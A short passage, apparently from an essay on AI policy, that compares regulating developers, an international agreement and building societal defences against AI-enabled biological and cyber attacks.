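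Governments can also do both. The framework Anthropic (2026) published in June combines duties for developers with public investment to make biological and cyber attacks harder. Scher and colleagues concede that their agreement could fail because of a secret project or a country that refused to join. If it did, hospitals and power companies would need the defences that Narayanan and Kapoor want them to build now.
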